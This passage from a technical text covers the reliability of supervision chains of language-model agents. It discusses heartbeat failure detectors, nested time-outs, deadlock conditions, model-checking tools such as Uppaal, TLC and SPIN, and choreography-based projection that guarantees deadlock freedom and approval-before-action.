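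A second check looked for states that a machine can't return to. For each pair of states, the tool determined whether some combination of children's states would let the machine move from the first to the second, and drew the results as a graph. In a sound design, a machine should be able to get from any state to any other. In the class ESfw_Endcap, no other state leads to OFF. Once such a machine has left OFF, a parent that commands OFF will never receive the report OFF.

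Hwong and colleagues examined 40 of the several hundred classes and found loops in 4 and unreachable states in 2 others. Each loop involved just two states, yet nobody had noticed them. Each search generally took less than a second, so developers could run one whenever they change a class.

These numbers don't give a failure rate for the detector. Hwong and colleagues don't say how they chose the 40 classes. The loop search also lets the children start in any combination of states, including some that may never occur in operation, so it may report loops that can't happen. The reachability check errs in the other direction. It can miss unreachable states because a path in the graph may need the children to change state in an order that never happens.

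### Why silence is ambiguous

A supervisor sees only the current run, and at some point it has to decide whether to keep waiting for an answer. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) defines a system as asynchronous if there is no limit on how long a message takes, how far clocks drift apart or how long an agent needs for one step. In such a system, a supervisor can't distinguish a crashed worker from a very slow one.

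Suppose L declares W1 dead after 30 seconds of silence. In one run, W1 crashes at the start, and L declares it dead. In a second run, W1 is healthy, but its first message takes 31 seconds to arrive. L receives the same messages in both runs for the first 30 seconds, so it must make the same decision in both, which is wrong in the second. A longer waiting period fails in the same way if the message is delayed even longer. If L never declares W1 dead, it waits forever in the first run.

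Chandra and Toueg studied what agents can achieve with information that may be wrong. A failure detector gives each agent a list of other agents that it suspects have crashed. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes this list as a mere hint about the state of the world, which is why researchers use the word "suspect".

Most failure detectors use heartbeats, short messages that each agent sends at regular intervals to show that it's running. If W1's heartbeat doesn't arrive in time, L adds W1 to its list of suspects. If the heartbeat arrives later, L removes W1 from the list and allows it more time in future. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) describes a common refinement in which the detector marks an agent only as suspected after a first missed heartbeat, and as crashed after repeated time-outs.

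Researchers judge a failure detector by its completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that it eventually suspects every crashed agent, while accuracy limits how often it suspects agents that are still running. Heartbeats make completeness easy to achieve because a crashed agent stops sending them. Perfect accuracy is impossible in an asynchronous system, where message delays have no limit, but *AllConcur* (2016) points out that delays are limited in practice, so a designer can make false suspicions very unlikely.

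Chandra and Toueg proved that even a poor detector is enough for consensus, in which a group of agents must agree on one decision although some may crash. If a majority of the agents keep running, the detector only has to ensure that, for each crashed agent, some running agent eventually suspects it permanently, and that from some time on nobody suspects one particular running agent. That agent can then lead the others to a decision. A supervision chain needs a better detector, because L has to judge each of its workers correctly and cannot infer W1's status from a reliable verdict on W2.

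The way these algorithms fail is a good model for supervision chains. If the detector keeps making mistakes, the agents may never reach a decision, which is a loss of liveness, but they preserve safety because they will not reach two different decisions. In a chain, a false suspicion should likewise cause a delay but never a second payment. Chandra and Toueg also mention a more drastic solution from a system called Isis, which forced a wrongly suspected process to crash so that the suspicion became true.

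Heartbeats require few messages in a chain if each agent reports only to its supervisor. For O, L, W1 and W2, three messages per interval would be enough. In classic implementations, according to *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022), every monitored process sends its heartbeats to all the others, which would take twelve messages for the same four agents.

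Heartbeats can't detect a livelocked worker that still sends them. This matters for language-model agents, because the program that runs the agent can easily keep sending heartbeats while a call to the language model hangs or the agent retries the same broken tool. L would correctly conclude that W1 has not crashed, but L needs a deadline for the task itself to notice that W1 isn't making progress.

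### Checking a deadline

Checking a requirement such as "L answers within 65 seconds" needs a model with clocks, such as a timed automaton. *A Tutorial on Uppaal 4.0* (Behrmann, David and Larsen, 2006) defines a timed automaton as a finite state machine with clock variables that all advance at the same speed. Uppaal is a model checker for networks of these automata. A step can reset a clock to zero. Conditions on the clocks, called guards and invariants, respectively limit when a step is allowed and how long the automaton may stay where it is.

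Confusing guards with invariants changes the result. Suppose a modeller wants W1 to report within 30 seconds. A guard x ≤ 30 on the reporting step allows W1 to report in that time but doesn't require it to, so W1 can let the time pass and then be unable to report at all. An invariant x ≤ 30 on the busy state forces W1 to leave that state within 30 seconds. The model then contains no late workers, so a proof based on it doesn't cover what happens when a call to the language model takes 40 seconds. For an unreliable worker, the invariant belongs on the supervisor's waiting state, where it represents a time-out that the supervisor's own program can enforce.

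Uppaal has an operator for responsiveness, written p --> q. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* explains it as "if p then eventually q", so it sets no deadline. As *Verifying Real-time Commit Protocols Using Dense-time Model Checking Technology* (2012) notes, Uppaal does not directly support answers within a fixed time. Modellers get around this with an observer, an extra automaton that follows the messages without influencing them. For the link between O and L, the observer resets its clock x when O sends do(t) and enters a state called pending. It leaves pending when L answers. Uppaal then checks

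```
A[] Obs.pending imply x <= 65
```

which means that in every reachable state, a pending command is at most 65 seconds old. The deadline has turned a liveness property into a safety property, and a violation is now a finite run that ends with a command still pending after more than 65 seconds.

*Model Checking Classes of Metric LTL Properties of Object-Oriented Real-Time Maude Specifications* (2010) uses the same idea in another tool, which searches for a state where the clock exceeds the limit. In one model of medical systems, a clock made the number of states infinite, so an ordinary liveness check would never have finished, but the search still found a counterexample. Modellers don't have to design every observer themselves, because catalogues such as Gruhn and Laue's, discussed in *A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time* (2022), provide templates for common timing requirements.

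An observer that resets its clock at every command can reintroduce the problem of overridden commands. If a supervisor repeats do(t) every 20 seconds, the clock will never exceed the limit, even if the worker never answers. The observer should start one clock per task and ignore repeated commands.

### Time-outs inside time-outs

In a chain, the right time-out for one agent depends on the time-outs of the agents below it. Suppose L allows W1 two attempts of 30 seconds each at its task, and then needs up to 5 seconds to report to O. If messages arrive instantly, L may need

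$$2 \times 30 + 5 = 65 \text{ seconds}$$

to answer O, even though L and W1 are both working as designed. O must therefore wait at least 65 seconds. Suppose its developer has chosen 45:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | O sends do(t) to L, and L sends do(t1) to W1 |
| 30 s | The first attempt runs out of time, and L starts the second |
| 45 s | O gives up on L and assigns t to another team lead |
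| 60 s | W1 finishes its second attempt |
| 65 s | L reports done to O |

At 45 seconds, W1 is halfway through its second attempt, and from then on two teams are doing the same job. This wastes some computing time if the job is a sales report, but if the job is to pay an invoice, the company may pay twice. O might also mistake L's "done" report at 65 seconds for an answer from the new lead, unless reports carry the sender's name and a task number.

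A model checker can find this fault if the modeller writes the safety property that O never reassigns a task while L is still working on it. The counterexample would be the table above. The property holds if the time-out is somewhat longer than 65 seconds, to allow for message delays, and L keeps to its own limits.

O could instead send cancel(t) and wait for L to confirm before reassigning the task. This rules out duplicate work without any assumption about timing, but if L is dead, the confirmation never comes and O waits forever. As a third option, L could report working at 30 seconds and O could restart its clock. O then has to limit the number of extensions, or a livelocked L could keep O waiting indefinitely.

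The wait roughly doubles with each link added to the chain. If O also allows L two attempts and needs 5 seconds to report, H has to wait 2 × 65 + 5 = 135 seconds. The wait is 555 seconds over five links and about 75 minutes over eight.

This calculation only works if the software enforces a limit on the chain's depth. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system of agents that searches for mathematical proofs and lets a prover create sub-provers, which can create their own. The intended depth limit was 5. It held when GPT-5.4 was the prover, but the chains reached a depth of 8 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 108 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nothing in the output of these runs showed that the limit had failed.

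### Recording a missing answer

When a time-out expires, the supervisor's program has to record something. The proof-search system shows what goes wrong if it records "no".

Xu and colleagues ran their system on an open problem about error-correcting codes, for which no proof checker could verify the results. Three language models reviewed each claimed complete proof, and the system accepted it only if all three approved. If a reviewer's answer was unreadable or the call to it failed, the program stored "approved = false", the same value it stored for a real rejection.

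In three runs totaling 186 hours, twelve attempts reached the reviewers, who approved none unanimously. Of the 36 stored reviews, 10 contained no judgment. All 10 came from the Claude reviewer; 8 had no readable output and 2 were errors in the call. Each was in a different round of review, so in 10 of the 12 rounds the system could not have accepted any proof, however good. The runs finished normally, and the operators got no warning.

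A check of responsiveness would have passed, because every request for a review received a value. The formula holds whether the reviewer chose that value or the program filled it in, so the property is useful only if answer(t) stands for a message that the worker itself produced.

The missing reviews probably didn't change the outcome of these twelve rounds. Only the Gemini reviewer approved anything, and the GPT reviewer returned a genuine rejection every time, so each attempt would have failed anyway. Missing reviews would have done harm if a proof had been correct, because the system would still have rejected it.

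Leaving out the missing reviews would have been riskier. In three rounds, the Gemini reviewer approved an attempt that the GPT reviewer rejected. The Claude reviewer delivered real judgments in only two of the twelve rounds, so its review was missing in at least one of those three, and only the GPT reviewer's rejection prevented acceptance. If the GPT call had also failed, a rule that counted only the reviews received would have accepted a claimed solution on one vote.

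So the program correctly withheld approval when a review was missing, but it should have recorded the reason. Xu and colleagues suggest storing abstention and rejection separately and alerting the operator as soon as a review is missing. The alert is needed even when another reviewer has rejected the attempt. Without it, the rejection decides the round and nobody notices the broken reviewer, as would have happened in all ten rounds here.

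The study covers only one problem and twelve rounds of review, and Xu and colleagues have not established why the Claude reviewer failed. They suspect the program could not parse its long answers. But the argument for a separate value doesn't depend on the cause, because the stored reviews would look the same after a network failure.

In the running example, L should have a fifth status report, "no answer", for when W1's second attempt times out. L's own clock triggers the report, so L can answer O within 65 seconds even if W1 is dead. O then knows that nobody has judged the task impossible and that W1 may still be working on it.

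## Deadlock: agents that wait for each other

Time-outs help when a worker has crashed, because its supervisor can give the task to another worker. They help less in a deadlock, where every agent is running and following its program, but each is waiting for something another must provide first. A replacement worker with the same program may well get stuck in the same way. Deadlocks in a supervision chain come from rings of waiting agents, competition for shared resources, and supervisors that exit while a worker still needs them.

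### The four classical conditions

The theory of deadlock comes from operating systems, where programs compete for resources such as files and printers. A deadlock over such resources requires four conditions at once:

- Mutual exclusion: only one agent at a time can use a resource.
- Hold and wait: agents keep the resources they have while they wait for more.
- No preemption: nobody can take a resource away from the agent that holds it.
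- Circular wait: there is a ring of agents, each waiting for a resource that the next one holds.

Suppose W1 and W2 both need the accounts database and the report template, each of which has a lock that only one worker can hold at a time. W1 locks the database first, and W2 locks the template first. If both get their first lock before either gets its second, they wait for each other forever. L is waiting for both workers and O is waiting for L, so the whole chain stops.

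A designer can prevent this by removing any one of the four conditions:

| Condition removed | Rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Each worker gets its own copy of the template | Somebody has to merge the copies |
| Hold and wait | A worker takes both locks together or neither | Resources stand idle, and a worker may wait a long time |
| No preemption | L can take a lock back from a worker | L has to undo half-finished work |
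| Circular wait | Every worker locks the database before the template | A worker may hold the database longer than it needs to |

The last rule also works for more locks if the locks are numbered and agents request them only in increasing order. The agent that holds the highest-numbered lock in use can only request locks with higher numbers, which no agent holds, so it can always continue. Agents that edit code commonly work on separate copies, but *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a laboratory can't copy an instrument for each agent.

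Agents can also deadlock without any locks, because they wait for messages as well as resources. Suppose W1 asks for L's approval to run a resource-intensive query and waits for the answer. If L's program accepts only final results while it waits for its workers, it never processes the request, and both agents wait forever. Letting L handle approval requests while it waits fixes this.

Agents can wait for each other in a ring without being deadlocked. If L needs a result from only one of its workers, W2 can still release L while L and W1 are waiting for each other. A deadlock can also occur without a ring. If L exits while W1 is waiting for L's approval, W1 is stuck, although L isn't waiting for anything. A program that looks for rings would miss this deadlock, but a model checker that looks for states with no next step would find it, provided the model distinguishes finished agents from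 stuck ones.

The model checker's search can miss a deadlock that involves only some of the agents. If L and W1 are stuck but another agent keeps sending heartbeats, the system as a whole can always take another step, so the search reports no deadlock. A responsiveness check would find the fault because O never gets its answer.

### Competition among language models

Language-model agents can easily run into such deadlocks when nobody sets an order. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five models on the dining philosophers, a problem Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. At each step, an agent can take the left or right fork, release what it holds, or wait. If all five take their left fork at the same time, no forks remain and nobody can eat.

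With the default prompt, no messages and all agents acting at once, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest deadlock rate of the five models. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules around it:

| Setting for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Episodes | Deadlock rate |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 30 | 90.0% |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% |
| Three rounds | 20 | 0% |
| Five rounds | 20 | 5.0% |
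| No messages, but the prompt fixes who takes which fork first | 20 | 0% |

Agents can't react to each other's plans before acting if they have only a single round, but three rounds let them revise their plans until the plans fit together. The observed rate of zero comes from only 20 episodes and is consistent with a true rate of up to about 16 percent.

The rates also depend on a broad definition of deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count a deadlock if, after any step, agents hold all the forks and nobody has two, even though an agent could still release its fork and let a neighbour eat. They also count episodes that run out of time. GPT-5.2 had a deadlock rate of 25 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for agents that acted at random.

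The philosophers are peers, so none of them can tell the others what to do. In a supervision chain, L could assign the forks or let the workers act in turn. Gemini had no deadlocks when the agents acted one at a time, but Claude Opus 4.5 still had a deadlock rate of 60 percent because its agents often waited until time ran out. The results are most relevant to a team lead that gives its workers shared resources and leaves them to work out the order.

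### Circular delegation

Circular delegation, in which agent A gives a task to B and B gives it back, can cause deadlock or livelock. If A doesn't accept new tasks while it waits for B, the two agents deadlock. If it does, they can pass the task back and forth forever, which is livelock.

One formula covers both outcomes. Allegrini and colleagues require that every call from one agent to another eventually gets a response:

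$$G\,(\text{call} \rightarrow F\,\text{response})$$

In the deadlock, both calls stay open, while in the livelock the agents keep opening new calls without answering any. The number of open calls in a livelock grows without limit, so a modeller has to set a maximum to keep the model finite. A run that exceeds this maximum is a warning of possible livelock.

To prevent circular dependencies, the host agent in their model arranges the sub-tasks in a directed acyclic graph, a plan whose arrows never lead back to their starting point. It starts a sub-task only after all those before it are complete. But the graph covers only the host agent's own plan, so it doesn't show where a sub-task goes if the agent that receives it delegates it further.

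A simple safeguard is to attach to each task a list of the agents that have handled it. If W1 tries to give t1 back to L, L finds its name on the list and refuses. Sub-tasks have to inherit the list. Otherwise, W1 could hand the same work back under a new name. If W1 only needs information from L, it should report that it is blocked instead of delegating.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

The best-known deadlock in an autonomous system occurred in May 1999, when NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. The program's structure resembled a supervision chain. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard et al., 1999) describes how ground operators set goals, a planner turned them into a plan, and an executive broke the plan down into commands for the flight software. Monitors sent information about the spacecraft's state back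 up.

NASA researchers had checked part of the executive two years earlier. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model for SPIN, a model checker. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and each search took at most 20 seconds. SPIN found five errors, four of which arose because processes interleaved in unexpected ways. The developers said testing would probably not have found them.

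One of the errors was a missed signal. A background process compared the spacecraft's state with the conditions that running tasks relied on, such as a camera being switched on. It slept when there was nothing new and woke when it received a signal. SPIN found a run in which the process checked for changes and found none, but something changed and the signal arrived before the process fell asleep. The signal could only wake a sleeping process, so it had no effect, and the process slept through the change. Havelund and colleagues proposed combining the check and the start of the wait into one uninterruptible step.

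Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on Monday, 17 May 1999. On Tuesday morning, it failed to command the ion engine to shut down, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). The executive had stopped, although the rest of Remote Agent was still working. The cause was the same error in a different part of the code, where two processes relied on each other's signals:

| Step | Event |
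|---|---|
| 1 | Process A checks for a new signal from process B, finds none, and decides to sleep |
| 2 | B sends A a signal, which has no effect because A is still awake |
| 3 | B finds no new signal from A and goes to sleep |
| 4 | A goes to sleep |

Each process was now waiting for a signal that only the other could send. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not produced this order of events. The 1997 check could not have found the error either, because the programmers wrote this code after the check ended.

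The flight team found the cause on Tuesday afternoon. They wrote a patch, but it was not sent because they had not tested it enough and the deadlock was unlikely to happen again. Remote Agent had met about 70 percent of its objectives by then, and it completed the rest in a new six-hour run on Friday.

Over the following weekend, Havelund and colleagues tested whether model checking could have found the error. Some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and the others modelled these without knowing where the error might be. The model checker reported the deadlock on Sunday. The test was only partly blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search.

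*Model Checking Programs*, a paper that discusses the Remote Agent errors, concludes that many deadlocks arise at a level of detail that designs don't usually cover. The same could happen in a chain of language-model agents, where a check of the message protocol would not find a missed signal in the software that wakes L when a report arrives.

### Writing and repairing a protocol with TraceFix

TraceFix applies this kind of search to the protocols of language-model agents before anyone runs them. Other methods derive the agents' programs in a way that rules out deadlock from the start, whereas TraceFix has a language model write a protocol and then repair the faults that a model checker finds. The process has four steps:

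1. The language model reads a description of the task and writes a topology, which lists the agents, the shared resources, and the channels between agents. Each channel has a list of permitted messages. In the running example, the channel from L to W1 would permit do and cancel.
2. It writes a program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary pseudocode. Wherever an agent will have to make a decision, such as approving or rejecting a draft, the program contains an "either/or" with a branch for each option.
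3. A translator turns the programs into TLA+, a formal language for transition systems, and the model checker TLC searches the reachable states. It looks for deadlocks, for locks that two agents hold at once, and for locks still in use or messages still unread when the agents have finished.
4. If TLC finds a fault, the language model receives the counterexample and rewrites the PlusCal programs but not the topology. TLC then searches again.

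The search is exhaustive only within set limits. By default, a channel can hold three messages, and TLC reports any run that would exceed this limit as a violation.

Xia and colleagues wrote 48 tasks in 16 families, including software releases, medical consultations and semiconductor manufacturing, and had Claude Opus 4.6 design a protocol for each. Thirty protocols passed verification at the first attempt, and the rest passed after at most four repairs. First-attempt passes were less common on harder tasks, dropping from 14 of the 16 easy tasks to 4 of the 16 hard ones. The largest verified protocol had 7.7 million states. On average, each task took about 10 minutes and cost about $4.33.

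Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repair attempts. Searches that took too long prompted 5, syntax errors 3, and an unread message 1. All nine tasks that used only locks, without message channels, passed at the first attempt. These included dining philosophers with seven agents, for which Claude wrote a correct locking order. Gemini's failures in DPBench occurred in a different setting, where each agent had to choose its own actions without a common protocol.

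In 7 of the 20 deadlocks, an agent chose which sender to receive from before any message had arrived. Suppose L offers a task to both workers and only the one that is free replies. If L's program chooses "receive from W1" and then waits, it will miss a reply from W2. The repair combines choosing and receiving into one step, so that L can only choose a sender whose message has arrived. Some of these deadlocks may reflect a misunderstanding of how PlusCal handles "either/or" rather than a poor plan for coordination.

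### A supervisor that exits too early

Another 6 of the 20 deadlocks occurred because a coordinating agent stopped while others still needed it. In the running example, suppose L expects one report from each worker, acknowledges each report, and exits after two. Each worker waits for the acknowledgement before continuing. If a tool call fails, the worker reports the failure and tries again.

| Step | Event | Reports L has counted |
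|---|---|---|
| 1 | L sends do(t1) to W1 and do(t2) to W2 | 0 |
| 2 | W1's database call fails; W1 reports failed, and L acknowledges it | 1 |
| 3 | W2 reports done, and L acknowledges it | 2 |
| 4 | L reports done to O and exits | 2 |
| 5 | W1's second call succeeds, and W1 reports done | 2 |
| 6 | W1 waits for an acknowledgement | 2 |

Nobody will ever read the third report. W1 can still send it, because sending always succeeds in TraceFix's channels, but W1 then waits forever for an acknowledgement. If W1 didn't need one, it would finish normally and there would be no deadlock, but TLC would still report the unread message. A worse error in the sequence is that O has received "done" for a sales report without revenue figures, and TraceFix doesn't check for that directly.

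L should record which workers have finished instead of counting reports:

```
before:  repeat until count = 2
           receive a report and acknowledge it
           count := count + 1

after:   repeat until W1_done and W2_done
           receive a report and acknowledge it
           if the report is "done", set the sender's flag
```

Xia and colleagues describe the same fault in a task where seven agents write a survey paper. A data analyst exited after serving each researcher once. When a reviewer asked one researcher for a revision, the researcher requested new figures, but nobody read the request. The reviewer then waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. The counterexample had 97 steps. Claude's first repair gave the analyst a flag for each researcher, and its second fixed a similar early exit in the reviewer's program.

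A protocol that passes these checks may still be useless. If every agent exited immediately, there would be no deadlocks, no locks in use and no unread messages, so TLC would accept the protocol. The study's protocols were not empty, since agents using them completed most of their objectives in simulated runs. But a milder version of the problem occurred when a search took too long and the repair sometimes simplified the retries in the model or lowered the channel limit. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such a repair can remove behaviour that the task requires. When they later reran five of the hard tasks, one, a manufacturing task, did not finish within 300 seconds even at the default limit.

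### Requiring answers without requiring an end

TraceFix checks only safety properties. Xia and colleagues leave out liveness because a correct protocol may contain a loop that never ends. In their example, a reviewer may keep rejecting a draft indefinitely. Although correct, this protocol would fail a requirement that every run must end.

This is a good reason not to require termination, but liveness properties can be more limited. A modeller could require a verdict on each draft:

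$$G\,\big(\text{submit}(n) \rightarrow F\,\text{verdict}(n)\big)$$

Here n is the number of the draft. A reviewer who stops replying violates the formula, but one who rejects every draft does not. The 1997 check of Remote Agent used a similar formula for the background process, which was supposed to run forever. That formula required that whenever a condition failed, the tasks that relied on it would eventually be informed. Three of the five errors violated it.

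Checking such formulas takes more work, partly because they need fairness assumptions. TraceFix's PlusCal programs already assume that an agent which stays able to act will eventually do so. This ensures that a reviewer eventually reads a draft in its queue, because the draft stays there until it is read. But if a worker needs a lock that other workers keep taking and releasing, it can take the lock only when it is free, so it may wait forever without violating the assumption. The modeller then needs the stronger assumption that an agent which is repeatedly able to act will eventually do so, even if it is sometimes unable to. Software that grants locks in the order they were requested would justify this assumption.

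The modeller also has to decide which commands need an answer. The repaired L keeps reading reports until both workers are done. If W1's database call fails every time, W1 and L exchange messages forever and O receives nothing. TLC finds no deadlock, but a responsiveness check on the link between O and L fails. The same happens if L's task includes an endless review in which every draft gets a verdict but O never gets an answer. L can avoid both problems by reporting `failed` to O after a set number of failed calls and `blocked` after a set number of rejections. The review can then continue for as long as O tells L to keep submitting drafts.

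## Deriving each agent's program from one description of the whole exchange

Many of the deadlocks in the previous section arose because one agent's program waited for a message that no other program would send. Developers can avoid such mismatches by writing one description of the whole exchange and using a tool to derive each agent's program from it, which is called projection. If the description contains the line "L sends do(t1) to W1", the tool puts a send into L's program and the matching receive into W1's, so it never produces one without the other.

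### Choreographies and session types

Computer scientists call such a global description a choreography. *Caos* (2023), which presents a tool for experimenting with choreography languages, uses a small supervision chain as its example. With the names from the running example, it looks like this:

```
L -> W1: do(t1) ;  L -> W2: do(t2) ;  ( W1 -> L: done  ||  W2 -> L: done )
```

The bars mean that the two replies can come in either order. A choreography is realisable if separate agents, each following its own program, together produce the behaviour it describes.

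Multiparty session types apply the same idea to type checking. A global type lists the messages and what each may contain, projection turns it into a local type for each participant, and a type checker compares each participant's program with its local type. *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (McDermott and Yoshida, 2026) explains that this can guarantee that no participant receives an unexpected kind of message, that participants never get stuck waiting for each other, and that a participant ready to communicate with another eventually does. The paper contrasts this top-down approach with a bottom-up one, which has no global type and model-checks the local types together.

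Standard projection fails on some descriptions. Suppose O sends L either "go" or "stop". In the "go" branch, W1 should then send its figures to L, and in the "stop" branch it should do nothing. But W1 receives no message showing which branch O chose. Usually, an agent not involved in a choice must either behave the same way in every branch or be able to tell the branches apart by the next message it receives. Otherwise the projection is undefined, and the developer has to rewrite the description.

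### The message-sequence-chart language

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) remove this condition in ZipperGen, a language and Python system for coordinating language-model agents. They base it on message sequence charts, diagrams that show each agent as a vertical line and each message as an arrow between two lines. A workflow, their name for a global description, consists of six constructs:

| Construct | Meaning |
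|---|---|
| ε | do nothing |
| msg A(x) → B(y) | A sends x, and B stores it as y |
| act A : y = f(x) | A runs f on x and stores the result as y |
| P ; Q | P comes before Q |
| if c@B then P else Q | B evaluates c, and the agents continue with P or Q |
| while c@B do P exit Q | B evaluates c before each round; the agents repeat P while it holds, then do Q |

The function f can be a call to a language model, an ordinary calculation, an operation with outside effects or a question to a human. The theory treats all of these as opaque blocks. Agent A passes in x and gets some y back, and the proofs have to hold whatever y is.

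Every choice and every loop has a named owner, B in the table. Only the owner evaluates the condition, using its own variables. The other agents learn the result from control messages, which the developer doesn't write because projection adds them:

- For a message from A to B, A's program gets a send and B's gets a receive. The other programs get nothing.
- An action by A appears only in A's program.
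- For a choice, the owner evaluates the condition and sends the result to every other agent that has something to do in either branch. Each of these agents waits for the result and then follows its part of the chosen branch.
- For a loop, the owner sends the result before every round and once more when the loop ends.

Control messages carry a tag that ordinary messages can't have, so an agent can't confuse the two. In the example with "go" and "stop", O's decision now reaches W1 as well, and the projection exists, as it does for every workflow that passes the type check. Control messages add traffic. A loop of three rounds needs four of them for each participating agent other than the owner.

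ZipperGen's *Global workflows for LLM agents* contains another description that common versions of the standard rule reject. In it, an editor decides whether a draft tweet is good enough. If it is, the editor sends it to the user. Otherwise, the writer revises it and sends it. The user has to know whose message to wait for, and learns this from the editor's control message.

### The review example

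The semicolon is easy to misread. Suppose O sends a plan for changing the accounts database to W1, which will execute it, and to W2, which will review it:

```
msg O(plan) -> W1(plan)
msg O(plan) -> W2(plan)
act W2 : critique = review(plan)
msg W2(critique) -> O(critique)
act W1 : result = execute(plan)
msg W1(result) -> O(result)
```

The order of the lines constrains only steps of the same agent, so W1 need not wait for the review even though it is listed before the execution. W1's derived program is "receive the plan, execute it, send the result", which doesn't involve W2. W1 can therefore finish while W2 is still reviewing, and its result can reach O before the critique does. O's program still reads the critique first, while the result waits in a queue, but by then W1 has changed the database.

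To make W1 wait, the developer replaces the last two lines with a choice that O owns:

```
if acceptable(critique) @ O then
    act W1 : result = execute(plan)
    msg W1(result) -> O(result)
else
    act O : result = "rejected"
```

W1 has something to do in the first branch, so projection adds a control message from O to W1. W1's program becomes:

```
receive plan from O
receive decision from O
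if decision = true then
    result = execute(plan)
    send result to O
```

Now W2 reviews the plan and sends the critique to O. O receives the critique, decides, and sends the decision to W1. W1 receives the decision and executes the plan. Each step depends on the one before it, so no message delay can put the execution before the review.

### The deadlock-freedom theorem

A run is complete when every agent has reached the end of its program and no message remains unread. Bollig, Függer and Nowak call a set of agent programs deadlock-free if every partial run can be extended to a complete one. They prove that the programs derived from any well-typed workflow are deadlock-free. They also prove that, apart from the control messages, the complete runs of the derived programs are exactly the runs that the workflow describes.

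Their definition is stricter than a common one, under which a system is deadlock-free if it stops only once every participant has finished. Prokić, Prokić and colleagues (2025), in *On Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types for Federated Learning*, point out that a system can meet the common definition even if one participant waits forever while others keep exchanging messages. Such a run violates the stricter definition because it can't be extended to a complete one. The early exit in the TraceFix example, which left W1's third report unread, also violates it.

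Informally, the theorem holds because, in the earliest line of the workflow that some agent has yet to finish, at least one agent can take a step. The agents in that line have finished everything before it, so none of them is waiting for anything else. If the line is a message, the sender can send it at once, because sending only puts the message in a queue. If the sender has already sent it, the message is at the front of the receiver's queue, because the receiver has read all earlier messages from that sender, so the receiver can read it.

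The full proof must handle agents that reach the later parts of a workflow at different times, as when W1 executes the plan while W2 is still reviewing. Its central result, the Zipper lemma, shows that agents that are behind can always finish the earlier part in a way that fits the later steps already taken.

Bollig, Függer and Nowak checked the proofs of both theorems in Lean 4, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean proofs cover the mathematical definition of projection. Developers run a separate Python program, which follows this definition closely but could contain its own errors.

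The theorem also assumes that every message arrives, that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent, and that every action returns a result. The theory covers only finite runs, so every loop must end. This excludes a chain meant to accept commands indefinitely.

The theorem guarantees only that a complete run remains possible, much like the weakened progress formula for the Wheel, and not that a loop will end. If W2 rejects every draft forever, the theorem still holds, because W2 could have accepted in each round. To ensure that the loop ends, a developer has to add a limit. In one ZipperGen example, two language models exchange opinions on a diagnosis such as sepsis until they agree or a counter in the code reaches the maximum number of rounds, in which case the workflow returns "unknown".

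### Workflows that a model writes at run time

The theorem applies to every well-typed workflow, whoever wrote it, so ZipperGen lets a language model write workflows while the system is running. The model receives the task, a list of workers and a list of permitted actions. By default, the workflow must be a fixed sequence of those actions, but the developer can also allow choices, loops or new actions. If the workflow passes a check, ZipperGen projects and runs it. Otherwise, it can return the error to the model for another attempt.

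The new workflow has its own workers and cannot use the agents or variables of the workflow that called it. From the outside, it behaves like a single action that returns a value. A supervisor can therefore plan new delegations during a job without anyone repeating the proof. TraceFix, by comparison, has to search the states of each new protocol.

Bollig, Függer and Nowak tested this on small arithmetic problems, which the model had to divide among three calculator agents. Each model had ten runs with up to eight attempts per run:

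| Model | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B and 14B, each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are older models, so their acceptance rates are weak evidence of how current ones would perform. In half of the runs, the expression contained a division by zero, and the instructions set the value of the whole expression to 0 in that case. In every wrong workflow, the agents exchanged their messages without getting stuck but applied this rule only to the division and returned −10. GPT-4.1 made this mistake in four of its five runs on that expression, although the checker had accepted all its workflows at the first attempt.

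### Acting only after an approval

A common requirement in a supervision chain is that a worker may take a certain step only after a human has approved it. Suppose H must approve an invoice before W1 pays it. Writing the approval on the line above the payment isn't enough, for the same reason as in the review example. The payment has to be in a branch that H owns:

```
act H : ok = approve(invoice)
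if ok @ H then
    act W1 : receipt = pay(invoice)
else
    ε
```

The requirement itself needs a precise notion of "after". In a message sequence chart M, an event h comes causally before an event e, written h <ₘ e, if a path leads from h to e through successive steps of the same agent and through messages. The requirement is then

$$\forall e\,\big(\text{pay}(e) \rightarrow \exists h\,(\text{approve}(h) \wedge h <_M e)\big)$$

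where approve(h) means that h is H's decision to take the first branch. Every run of the derived programs satisfies this formula, because W1 can't reach the payment without first receiving H's control message. The order would also hold if H sent its answer to O and O owned the choice. But then O's condition would determine whether an answer such as "yes, but only half" counts as approval.

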